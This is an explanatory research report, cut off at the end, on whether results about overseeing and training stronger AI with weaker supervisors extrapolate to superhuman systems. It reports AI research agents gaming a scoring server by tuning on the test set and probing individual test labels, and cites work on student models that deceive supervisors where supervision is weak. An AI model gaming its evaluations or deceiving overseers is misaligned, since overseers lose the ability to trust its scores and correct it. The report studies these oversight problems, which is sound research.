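# Extrapolating oversight results from small capability gaps to superhuman gaps

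## The question, and how the gap and the recovery are measured

Overseeing an AI system means judging its work and using the judgements to train or correct it. For example, a person might mark an answer wrong, prefer one reply to another, or send back a piece of code. Developers train chat assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that human raters score highly. This works well as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. Scalable oversight is the study of what to do when they can't. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires.

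Researchers have gathered a fair amount of evidence on oversight, but nearly all of it comes from supervisors who are only somewhat weaker than what they oversee, or whose mistakes somebody else in the laboratory can catch. Researchers disagree about whether those results can be extrapolated to AI systems far more capable than any human. In this report, the supervisor is the person or model that supplies the labels or verdicts, the student is the more capable model that learns from them or is judged by them, and the capability gap is the difference in ability between the two on a stated measure.

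Some plans for making advanced AI safe depend heavily on whether oversight results from small capability gaps extend to superhuman ones. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) examines handing safety research to AI agents, which would have to perform loosely defined tasks that people supervise badly. Its leading candidates for training such agents are generalization from imperfect supervision and scalable oversight. There is little practical experience to draw on so far. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

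### Why nobody can run the direct test

"We cannot directly study this problem today," OpenAI wrote in *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023). There were two obstacles. The first, which Bowman and colleagues had identified a year earlier, was that no AI system yet exceeded people across the board. That obstacle shrinks as models improve, but the second, which concerns scoring, gets worse.

Suppose a superhuman assistant writes a million lines of code and a panel of engineers approves them. Measuring how often such panels err requires ground truth, meaning answers that are correct regardless of what the supervisor thinks. Here, that would be a list of the faults in the code. But anyone who could compile the list would be a better supervisor than the panel, and if nobody can compile it, the panel's error rate can't be measured. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* attributes the difficulty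 of overseeing smarter systems to this same problem. An overseer can read a weaker system's transcript, see what went wrong, fix it and try again, but can't reliably tell what went wrong from a smarter system's transcript.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a partial workaround. It estimates a model's performance on tasks too broad for any single expert by collecting labels that only rule out an answer, which a specialist can often supply without knowing the right one. This extends ground truth beyond one person's competence, but it still requires specialists who are right within their own fields.

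So researchers study smaller gaps, where the correct answers are known, and withhold those answers from the supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) did this using only models. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistaken ones. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the larger model, the student, outperforms its supervisor. It isn't obvious that it should, since training rewards the student for copying the supervisor's labels. The hope is that a large model already has most of the relevant knowledge from its earlier training on text, so the supervisor only has to show it which task to do, not teach it how.

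Other designs use human supervisors. In sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model that knows more about the subject than they do. Experts take no part until the end, when they check the result.

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge picks one. This is meant to give each debater a reason to expose the flaws in the other's case. An experimenter who knows the right answer can count how often the judge picks it.

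Each such experiment produces a gap and a score, and enough of them make a trend. The disputed inference extends that trend past the largest measured gap to gaps where nobody has an answer key. For the model experiments, it also changes the supervisor from a small language model to a person. Burns and colleagues point out two ways this change could make their results look too good. Future models will probably predict human opinion very well, so they may copy human errors more easily than today's large models copy a small model's errors. Many of the test tasks also probably appeared in some form in the large models' pretraining text, which makes the skill easier to draw out than one that no human ever wrote down. More data of the same type would not correct either problem.

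### Units for the gap

Nobody can extend a trend along an axis without a unit, and the choice of unit matters more than one might expect.

Burns and colleagues measured the gap in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into building a model. Their models spanned a factor of ten million in compute. Compute is convenient because developers know it exactly and it has no upper limit. But people have no training compute in this sense, so the scale can't show where a human supervisor falls or what counts as far beyond human. The same ratio of compute also doesn't always produce the same difference in skill. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, calculate from a standard scaling law that halving a model's error rate takes roughly ninety times the compute. At that rate, ten million times the compute cuts errors about twelvefold. That is a gap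 of 11 percentage points in accuracy on a task where the smaller model errs 12% of the time, but only 1.1 points where it errs 1.2% of the time.

Researchers can measure accuracy for both people and models, but it cannot exceed 100%. If a supervisor scores 60%, the gap can never be more than 40 points, however capable the student becomes, so accuracy is a poor measure of the superhuman gaps of interest.

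The same gap in percentage points can also correspond to very different gaps in the length of task a model can finish. An adaptation of a simple model that Fogelson and colleagues use illustrates this. If a task consists of many independent steps and one failed step ruins the whole, a model that gets 90% of steps right can finish tasks of between six and seven steps half the time, and one that gets 90.9% right can finish tasks of about seven. Models at 99% and 99.9% are also 0.9 points apart, but at the same 50% success rate the weaker one finishes tasks of about 69 steps and the stronger one tasks of about 693.

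Fogelson and colleagues give a general result that explains this, though they study competition between rich and poor AI developers rather than oversight. They compare models whose effective compute grows at different exponential rates. On any measure with an upper bound, the gap between two such models eventually closes. On an unbounded measure, it closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Task length has grown as a power of compute in the data so far, so the gap in task length would not close if that trend continued. The gap between the same two models may therefore be closing on one measure but not on another.

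Elo ratings, which come from chess, avoid the ceiling by scoring players against each other. If the supervisor has rating *E*ₛ and the student *E*ₜ, and the two meet in a contest, the formula predicts that the supervisor wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ₜ − *E*ₛ)/400)).

A student 400 Elo points ahead wins about 91% of contests. A lead of 800 points raises that to 99%, and 1,200 points to 99.9%, so equal increases in Elo produce smaller and smaller gains in win rate. A rating is also specific to a game. A model's lead in general ability may give it a large lead at hiding a flaw in code and hardly any at misleading a judge. The fitted curves in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) do have different slopes for different oversight games.

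Human expertise is the least precise of these units. Bowman and colleagues recruited five non-experts for each of two question sets. In each group, one person working without the model did far better than the rest, scoring 84% against 57% on exam-style questions and 89% against 49% on questions about a long story. Both also beat the model's best result, so there was no gap to study for them, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. On the story questions, the researchers created the gap by giving participants five minutes with a text that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Being short of time is a real handicap for a supervisor, but a different one from being unable to understand the text at any speed.

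Some capability gaps are only differences in quantity. If the student writes ten times as much code as before, the reviewer needs ten times as many hours, more colleagues, or a good way to sample the code. In a qualitative gap, the student does something that the supervisor can't follow or check, even with extra hours. Cotra's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which probably makes moves that top players couldn't reliably recognize as good. The program could learn from wins and losses alone because the rules of Go determine who won, but no comparable rules determine whether a piece of health advice was the best available.

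A qualitative gap is always relative to a particular supervisor, so experiments can include one. A layman judging a physics argument may well face such a gap, and the experiment still works because a physicist knows the right answer. Sandwiching can't include a gap that is qualitative for the experts too, because they couldn't grade the result. The point at which a gap becomes qualitative can't be read off any of the units above. A gap of 600 Elo points might fall well short of that point in one field and far beyond it in another.

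### Performance gap recovered, and the shortfall

For the other axis, how well the oversight worked, the usual score in the model experiments comes from Burns and colleagues. It takes three results on the same test: the supervisor's, the student's after training on the supervisor's labels, and the ceiling, which is what the student reaches when researchers train it on ground truth instead. Performance gap recovered, or PGR, is then

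PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well with weak labels as it would have with correct ones. Later work also uses PGR. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) follows the same procedure and formula, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) gave a team of AI agents the goal of raising PGR.

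PGR is a fraction, and the quantity it is a fraction of grows with the gap. It helps to keep a second number beside it, the shortfall, which is the ceiling minus the student's score: what weak supervision failed to recover, in points. The two are linked, since the shortfall equals (1 − PGR) × (ceiling − supervisor). Take one supervisor and two students of different strength:

| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR | Shortfall |
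|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller gap | 60 | 70 | 80 | 0.5 | 10 points |
| Larger gap | 60 | 79 | 98 | 0.5 | 19 points |

The shortfall nearly doubles between these two cases, from 10 points to 19, but a chart of PGR shows a flat line, which a reader might take to mean that oversight is keeping up. The contrast is starker in errors. The first student makes 30 mistakes per hundred questions where it could have made 20, while the second makes 21 where it could have made 2. To keep the shortfall at 10 points, the second student would have had to score 88, which is a PGR of 0.74. So PGR has to rise as the gap widens for the shortfall to stay constant.

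The second student scores higher, 79 against 70, and that may be all that matters to someone who wants a useful product. For oversight, the shortfall matters more, because it counts tasks that the model could have got right under better supervision but didn't, and the supervisor can't tell which ones they are.

Whether PGR is flat also depends on the scale. When the same scores are converted from percentages to log-odds, the scale that underlies Elo, PGR falls from 0.45 in the first case to 0.26 in the second. Neither scale is the correct one. But "recovery is constant" is a claim about both a model pair and a scale, and anyone who extrapolates it has implicitly chosen a scale.

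PGR has two other, more mundane weaknesses. When the supervisor scores nearly as well as the ceiling, PGR divides by a small number. If they score 78 and 80, a one-point fluctuation in the student's score moves PGR by 0.5. A PGR measured in one setting also may not carry over to another. One method found by Wen and colleagues' agents reached a PGR of 0.78 on small models, but when the researchers tried it on a production-scale model, the gain was within the noise.

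Computing the ceiling requires ground-truth labels, and so does scoring the student. Burns and colleagues say that such labels won't exist for tasks that humans can't evaluate. A forecast of PGR at a superhuman gap is therefore a forecast of a number that nobody could compute on those tasks.

### Steady, declining or broken

One question Burns and colleagues left for future research in 2023 was whether scaling laws could reliably extrapolate generalization error "across many orders of magnitude". People who have since taken a position have defended at least three different claims, which are easy to confuse.

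The most hopeful possibility is that recovery holds steady as the gap grows, or improves, as PGR did on the language benchmarks in Burns and colleagues' experiments. If that continues, the last measured value is a fair guide to the next one, though the shortfall can still grow when PGR is steady, as in the table.

The second claim is that recovery declines smoothly as the gap grows. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger gains when supervisor and student were close in size, for instance with 7 billion parameters each, than when a 1.5-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one. The size of the gap wasn't the only factor in those results, since larger students also made better use of the labels they got. Developers could plan around a smooth decline by fitting a curve, finding the gap at which recovery becomes too poor to rely on, and staying below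 it.

A break would take that option away, because the trend would change slope or direction at some gap, and extrapolating from smaller gaps would give wrong predictions for larger ones. Burns and colleagues, drawing on earlier theoretical work, discuss one mechanism that could cause this: the student stops doing the task as well as it can and starts predicting what its supervisor would say. If a student did this perfectly, the supervisor would find no errors in its answers, but its PGR would be exactly 0.

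Experiments have trouble distinguishing a steady decline from a break. Suppose PGR is 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45 at gaps of one, two, three and four orders of magnitude. A straight line through those points predicts 0.30 at seven. But if students begin to imitate their supervisors at five, PGR at seven could be 0, and the first four measurements would be the same.

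## Experiments in which a weak model trains a stronger one

Burns and colleagues found that PGR rose with student size on one kind of task, fell on another, and stayed near 0.1 on a third.

The supervisors and students were all pretrained models that the researchers fine-tuned, or trained further on one particular task. All belonged to the GPT-4 family, so they shared a general architecture and pretraining data, though they differed widely in compute.

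The experiments used three sets of tasks. The first was 22 public language benchmarks on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which the researchers turned into yes-or-no questions where guessing scores 50%. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model must find the best next move. The third was reward modeling, in which the model predicts which of two replies to a ChatGPT user a human rater preferred. Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on such predictions, so this task is the closest of the three to how people supervise AI today.

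### Three tasks, three trends

On the language benchmarks, larger students recovered more of the performance gap. The fraction recovered (PGR) was above 0.2 even when very weak supervisors trained students with many orders of magnitude more compute, and it often passed 0.5 for the largest students.

In chess, a student only slightly larger than its supervisor could reach a PGR above 0.4, but for any given supervisor, larger students had a lower PGR. With the smallest supervisors, it was close to zero. Because the models had seen chess games during pretraining, the researchers also tested them on the puzzles without fine-tuning. Some strong students trained by much weaker supervisors scored below that baseline. This drop doesn't show up in PGR, which compares a student with its supervisor rather than with its own performance before fine-tuning.

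On reward modeling, PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2, even for small gaps. This trend is the flattest of the three and in a sense the easiest to extrapolate, but if PGR stays at 0.1 however wide the gap becomes, weak supervision will always fail to recover nine tenths of it.

Burns and colleagues did not determine why reward modeling went so much worse than the language benchmarks. They did find that PGR rose by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 when they first trained the models on the text of the conversations and replies, without labels showing which replies the raters preferred. This extra training contained no information about the right answers, so it probably worked by making the task more familiar to the student. If so, the low PGR was partly due to this student and this task, and not only to the gap between student and supervisor.

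### Widening the gap from either end

An experimenter can widen the gap by enlarging the student or weakening the supervisor. On the language benchmarks, PGR rose with the size of the student and with the size of the supervisor, so it improved as the gap grew only if the supervisor stayed fixed. Using a smaller supervisor widened the gap but lowered PGR.

For superhuman AI, it matters more how results change as the student gets stronger than as the supervisor gets weaker, since models keep improving while unaided human ability stays roughly the same. Burns and colleagues also ran a small test of this on images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that scored 56.6%, and the students were two models that had learned from unlabeled images. The weaker student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 0.58. The stronger one reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%,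 a PGR of 0.42. The stronger student scored higher but fell further short of its ceiling, by 10.7 points rather than 3.0.

In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) kept the stronger of those students and varied the supervisor, making several versions of AlexNet by retraining its final layer for different numbers of steps. PGR was high when the supervisor came close to the student's ceiling of 74%, and it fell steadily as the supervisor got worse. The trend is clear, but a supervisor that has stopped training early may make different mistakes from one that has learned all it can. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* also widened the gap by using smaller supervisors, with a similar result.

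| Task | Student grows, supervisor fixed | Supervisor weakens, student fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks (Burns and colleagues) | PGR rises | PGR falls |
| Chess puzzles (Burns and colleagues) | PGR falls | PGR falls |
| Reward modeling (Burns and colleagues) | Roughly constant, near 0.1 | Seldom above 0.2 even at small gaps |
| Image classification (Burns and colleagues) | PGR falls, 0.58 to 0.42 | Not tested |
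| Image classification (Liu and Alahi) | Not tested | PGR falls |

As expected, the results in the right-hand column mostly show that worse supervisors give worse recovery. Only the results in the left-hand column are relevant to superhuman systems, and their trend is positive on some tasks and negative on others.

Both studies tried to reverse the decline. Liu and Alahi replaced the single supervisor with a group of specialists, and used the latest version of the student to choose which specialist to rely on for each example. This beat a single supervisor by more than 15% on the same image benchmark. The setup is a plausible model of human oversight, in which different people may each understand part of a task that no one understands fully.

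Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping, which crosses a wide gap in several small steps. In chess, the smallest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next, through two intermediate sizes to the final student. Accuracy had levelled off as students grew when there was a single large step, but it kept rising with three smaller ones, and PGR improved most for the largest students. Early trials showed only small gains on the language benchmarks and none on reward modeling. The researchers' explanation is that small steps help where PGR is much better at small gaps than at large ones, as it was in chess. If every small step recovers only a tenth of its gap, as in reward modeling, taking more of them won't help much.

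### How much the student copies

Burns and colleagues reason that with unlimited data, a student trained on its supervisor's labels would imitate the supervisor perfectly. So the student can outperform its supervisor only if it learns the task before it learns the supervisor's mistakes.

Signs of this appeared in the training runs. Students typically kept improving throughout training when the gap was small, but when it was large, their accuracy often rose and then began to drop before they had finished one pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 0.05 on reward modeling and 0.15 on the language benchmarks, but finding that moment requires ground truth, which a real supervisor wouldn't have.

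Larger students nevertheless copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students, and they agreed less with their supervisors overall in all three sets of tasks. This can be consistent with the finding about large gaps, because a large student can get worse late in training and still finish with fewer copied mistakes than a small student that never learned the task as well. If larger students continue to copy less, wider gaps should be easier to bridge than one might fear. The trend may not hold for human supervisors, because future models will have learned about human errors from their training data.

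The amount of supervision also matters. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) trained language models to reproduce a teacher model's predictions on 8 billion to 512 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. Students larger than their teachers outperformed them only when the data were limited. With enough tokens, the students' error rose again until it matched the teacher's. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites this as evidence that adding more weak labels eventually eliminates the gains, even across a large capability gap. These students learned mainly from their teachers, whereas a model under oversight would already be pretrained on broad text and need only a little fine-tuning, so the collapse might come much later in oversight or take a different form. Still, a PGR trend measured with a few thousand labels per task may not hold for a developer who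 trains on vastly more.

A teacher's effect on its student can also differ between familiar and unfamiliar text. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) varied the sizes of both teacher and student and trained each on 50 billion tokens. Every smaller teacher made an 8-billion-parameter student worse at predicting the kind of text it had trained on. Smaller teachers still helped on other kinds of text and on practical tasks, so a single recovery score would have hidden one of the two effects.

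### Letting the student disagree

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues changed what the student was rewarded for. Their confidence loss is

*L* = (1 − α) · CE(*f*, *f*ₛ) + α · CE(*f*, *f̂*).

Here *f* is the probability the student assigns to "yes" on a question, *f*ₛ is the probability in the supervisor's label, and *f̂* is the student's own prediction rounded to yes or no. CE, the cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as two predictions diverge. With α at 0, this is ordinary training on the supervisor's labels. As α rises, training increasingly rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where the supervisor disagrees. The researchers raised α gradually over the first fifth of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. At 0.75, the loss gives the student's own predictions three times the weight of the supervisor's labels.

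With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.80. For smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary training. It also greatly reduced the late drop in accuracy at large gaps.

EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, tried to reproduce the language results with one pair of models, Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters as supervisor and Llama 3 with 8 billion as student. The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 datasets where it had room to do so; on four others, every model scored almost perfectly. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. This is consistent with Burns and colleagues, whose curves show that the loss has little effect for models of about these sizes. EleutherAI therefore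 confirmed the basic phenomenon but did not test the most striking result, the jump to 0.80 at the widest gap.

Even if that jump is right, it needs careful interpretation. The confidence loss works by giving less weight to the supervisor's labels, so it can only succeed when the student's initial predictions are already good. They were good on many of the language benchmarks. Burns and colleagues found that their largest models could do about as well from a prompt with five solved examples as from fine-tuning on correct answers. Such a student needed little from a supervisor beyond an indication of the task. On a task where the student's initial predictions are confident and wrong, the same loss would reinforce the error.

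Another of their measurements suggests that student models contain more correct information than their answers show. The researchers used correct labels to fit a linear classifier to a model's internal activations, and it scored 72% on average across several language tasks. When they first fine-tuned the model on a weak supervisor's labels and then fitted the classifier in the same way, it scored 78%. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the right answers easier to extract from the activations, although extracting them still required correct labels.

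### When supervisor and student err alike

A supervisor can only teach a student something new if it is right where the student is wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far this explains the gains. Simple agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two models that are each right 90% of the time, with their errors scattered independently, will be right together or wrong together on 82% of questions. Their measure subtracts this expected agreement:

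κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The measure is 0 for models that agree no more than their accuracy would imply, and 1 for models that always agree. Unlike earlier measures of this type, it doesn't count two different wrong answers as agreement.

Goel and colleagues tested 12 pairs of supervisor and student on 15 of Burns and colleagues' language tasks. Students improved most where they had started out least like their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models. Similarity therefore mattered independently of accuracy, though accuracy explained a good part of the original correlation.

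They also checked where each student's right answers came from. On questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on ground truth got right, the weakly supervised student was right 71.9% of the time, which shows that it used knowledge the supervisor lacked. When the supervisor was right and the student trained on ground truth was wrong, the weakly supervised student was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues conclude that the supervisor passed on its own knowledge. Some of those answers may have been luck, because changing a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question always produces the right one.

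If Goel and colleagues are correct, though, the usual ceiling is too low. On average, the supervisors scored 79.2%, the students they trained 82.5%, and students trained on ground truth, who set the usual ceiling, 86.3%. This gives a PGR of about 0.46. Goel and colleagues estimate that a student combining its own knowledge with its supervisor's could reach 89.2%. Against that ceiling, the same students have a PGR of only 0.33, and their shortfall grows from 3.8 points to 6.7.

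The finding most relevant to extrapolation is that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this by sorting 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and comparing each model with models from other developers in the same group. They warn that if the trend continues, models will have less to learn from each other's labels, and an AI supervisor will more often miss the errors its student makes.

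This comparison was between models of similar ability, so it doesn't show that a weak supervisor and a much stronger student grow more alike as the gap widens. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agree less with a given supervisor, which suggests that they grow less alike, though the study didn't adjust for accuracy in the same way. The warning applies most directly when developers keep the gap small by using one strong model to check another. Goel and colleagues found that such judges already favour models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B, marking answers without a key, judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B to be right 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the Llama model was right 51% of the time and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

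All of these experiments assume that the student is trying to do the task. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) considers students that may deceive their supervisors when training objectives conflict. It starts from the premise that weak-to-strong generalization works because the student knows things that its supervisor doesn't. A student could therefore behave as intended on everything the supervisor understands but not on the rest, and nobody could tell from the supervisor's labels. An average score could also hide this if the supervisor understood most of the test questions. The split by Goel and colleagues is a better check because it scores the student separately on questions that the supervisor got wrong, but it too needs an answer key.

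### Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

People can often label easy problems correctly even when they can't label harder ones of the same kind. So another option is to train a model only on the problems they can label and hope that the skill carries over to the harder ones. The labels in such an experiment are all correct, so it tests only the effect of the gap in difficulty.

Chess puzzles are convenient for this because each has an Elo rating based on how often people solve it. Burns and colleagues trained models on puzzles below a cutoff, for example 900 or 1200, and tested them on puzzles of all ratings. On average, the models did better than before training, and they generally improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. But on the hardest puzzles, rated above 2000, they did no better than before training or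 slightly worse. Someone who had tested only up to 1500 would have seen a benefit and could easily have extrapolated it to puzzles above 2000, where there was none.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found a similar pattern more systematically. They estimated the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks from the answers of thousands of language models, using an Elo-like formula that treats each question as an opponent. They sorted each benchmark into ten bins of difficulty, trained seven models on one bin at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring bins and less on more distant ones, and at large enough distances it made the model worse than it had been. After training on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, a model did well on the next few bins, but its performance fell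 quickly from about the middle of the scale.

Earlier work had been more encouraging. According to Kordi and colleagues, Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on easy data often did about as well on hard problems as models trained on hard data. Kordi and colleagues think the results differ partly because earlier studies divided problems into only two or three difficulty levels, so training and test problems were never very far apart.

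Another reason is that the studies measured different things. Kordi and colleagues measured difficulty for models, which has little to do with difficulty for people. For instance, the number of reasoning steps in a problem correlated with their difficulty scores at 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another. They consider the use of human measures a flaw in the earlier studies. But oversight depends on difficulty for people, because that determines which problems people can label. A schoolteacher might be able to mark a problem in the hardest bin for models.

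The training method could also explain some of the difference. Kordi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on simpler versions of planning problems and found that performance on complex ones improved with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning. A form of reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for good attempts of its own, worked best. But *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) also used reinforcement learning, on problems at five levels of difficulty, and found that models trained on the easier levels did not generalize to the harder ones. A better training method may extend the range over which easy examples help, but nothing in these studies suggests that it removes the limit.

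### From small models to a production model

Wen and colleagues at Anthropic made the most direct attempt to scale a weak-to-strong method up to a much larger model. Their supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, their student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion, and the main task was again to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as research agents, then spent five days on the problem at a cost of about $18,000, and their best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

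That figure probably overstates how well the method works in general. The agents could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, so they were effectively tuning on the test set. One strategy was to try many random seeds and keep the best. Agents also worked out the correct labels of individual test questions by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, the team detected and disqualified entries that gamed the setup.

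Tests on new tasks are more informative. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to judging solutions in mathematics and code, readjusting only the methods' settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the human-tuned methods reached about half that. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the answers the student would have given without any training, which were much poorer on code.

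The production-scale trial used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system. The gain on the held-out test was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls the method used in that trial the agents' most effective, but according to the technical report that method had a PGR of 0.78, so nobody has reported how the method with a PGR of 0.97 performs at that scale.

Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit what the larger model knew, and don't regard the result as a fundamental limit. The method uses the untrained student's preference between two replies to correct the supervisor's labels. On the production data, that preference was too weak to correct much. They had asked the model only to pick A or B in a single token, and they suggest that letting it reason first might have produced a clearer signal.

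This explanation is reasonable, and one negative result with one method can't refute it. The trial also changed the model, the data and the training system together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of scale. But the method failed to draw out what the stronger model knows, which is the main purpose of weak-to-strong training. The failure also fits a pattern. The confidence loss and the agents' method that failed on code also relied on the student's own opinion, and such methods worked where that opinion was clear and mostly right. If that determines success, the size of the gap is a poor guide to what happens at the next scale, and the quality of the student's untrained opinion on the task is a more useful one.

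### How far the design can reach

Model experiments are well suited to testing extrapolation because they are cheap and quick, and they work for any pair of models on any task with known answers. A researcher could keep one supervisor fixed, measure PGR for a series of increasingly large students, and record a prediction for the largest before training it. A failed prediction would show that the trend breaks within the range of existing models, while several successful predictions would justify some confidence in extrapolating one step further.

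Burns and colleagues came close to this. While developing their methods, they set aside GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language benchmarks. The confidence loss then worked best at the widest gaps, which they hadn't used to design it. This shows that a method carried over to a larger gap, but only on language benchmarks, and it doesn't show whether a numerical forecast would carry over too.

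The benchmarks limit how wide a capability gap these experiments can test. On the four datasets that EleutherAI set aside, a supervisor with half a billion parameters already scored almost perfectly, so no student could do much better. Testing wider gaps requires harder tasks that still have trustworthy answers. In chess, a program can supply those answers well past human level, but for judging a chat assistant's replies, they come from people.

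A trend that held across all available models would still have to be checked with human supervisors. Burns and colleagues proposed testing whether the results look similar when the supervisor is a human clearly less capable than the model, such as by having third-grade children supervise the strongest models of the day.

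## Experiments in which non-experts judge experts or stronger models

An experiment with human supervisors has to put them at some disadvantage. Researchers recruit people who know little about the subject, limit the supervisors' time, or hide the text that a question is about. How far a result extrapolates depends heavily on which disadvantage they chose.

### Sandwiching, from proposal to first trial

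In Cotra's 2021 proposal, experts train a model to do a task well, and non-experts then try to match that result. She suggested that people who can't code might try to match software engineers, or people who speak only English might try to match bilingual speakers in training a translator. She expected the non-experts to need help, such as models that explain technical terms or ways to split a problem among many people.

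The proposal also included a test of scale, in which researchers would have to argue or demonstrate that the human work wouldn't grow much if the model were 10 or 100 times bigger, or if each task took 10 or 100 times longer to evaluate. That test bears directly on extrapolation, but none of the experiments with human judges described below includes it.

Bowman and colleagues ran the first trial in 2022, in a simplified form. Their participants only chatted with the 52-billion-parameter model rather than training it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. Each participant answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it. The figures below leave out the two participants who outperformed the model on their own.

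| | Exam-style questions | Questions on a long story, five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, four answers combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers with enough time (estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Individuals working with the model beat the model's best score on its own by about 10 points on both sets. If unaided people are the supervisor and experts are the ceiling, the equivalent of PGR is 0.55 on the exam questions and 0.63 on the story questions. The assisted individuals scored 15 and 17 points below the experts, respectively.

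Bowman and colleagues did not conclude that chatting with a model would be enough to oversee more capable systems. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which strategies worked. Nobody overseeing a superhuman system would have that feedback. Participants were also overconfident. When the combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the story questions.

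### What the people contributed

The 10-point gain is a good sign for wider gaps only if it came from a skill that still works on stronger models. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the data and found reason to doubt this. On the exam questions, participants averaged 4.5 turns with the model before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a second dataset, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. If careful cross-examination had produced the gain, we would expect longer conversations to produce more correct answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may instead have answered the questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. Another possible explanation is that hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes.

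A rough calculation favors the simple rule of using the model's answer when you don't know your own. With four options per question, a person who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 57%, as the unaided participants did. The model also scored 57% when asked directly. If the person uses the model's answer instead of guessing, the expected score is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75.5%, and the participants actually scored 75%. This assumes that the model does equally well on questions the person can't answer, which is generous, so the close match may be partly luck. On the story questions, the same rule predicts 72% and participants scored 77%. They probably did more than follow the rule, since they could search the story to check the model's claims. Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation and its accuracy on the story questions.

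Under this rule, the team's advantage over the model alone is *h*(1 − *m*), where *h* is the share of answers the person knows and *m* is the model's accuracy. With *h* at 0.43, the advantage falls from 18 points to 2 as the model's accuracy rises from 57% to 95%. The team's accuracy rises from 76% to 97% over the same range, so a chart of it would look like successful oversight even as the person's contribution shrank to almost nothing.

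Research on human–AI teams shows a similar pattern. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments. Teams typically did better than either the person or the AI system alone when the person was better at the task, but typically did worse than the system alone when the system was better. These experiments weren't about oversight, but they suggest that adding a person can go from helping to hurting as AI systems overtake people at a task. A trend measured only on one side of that point wouldn't reveal the change.

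### Deference and confirmation bias

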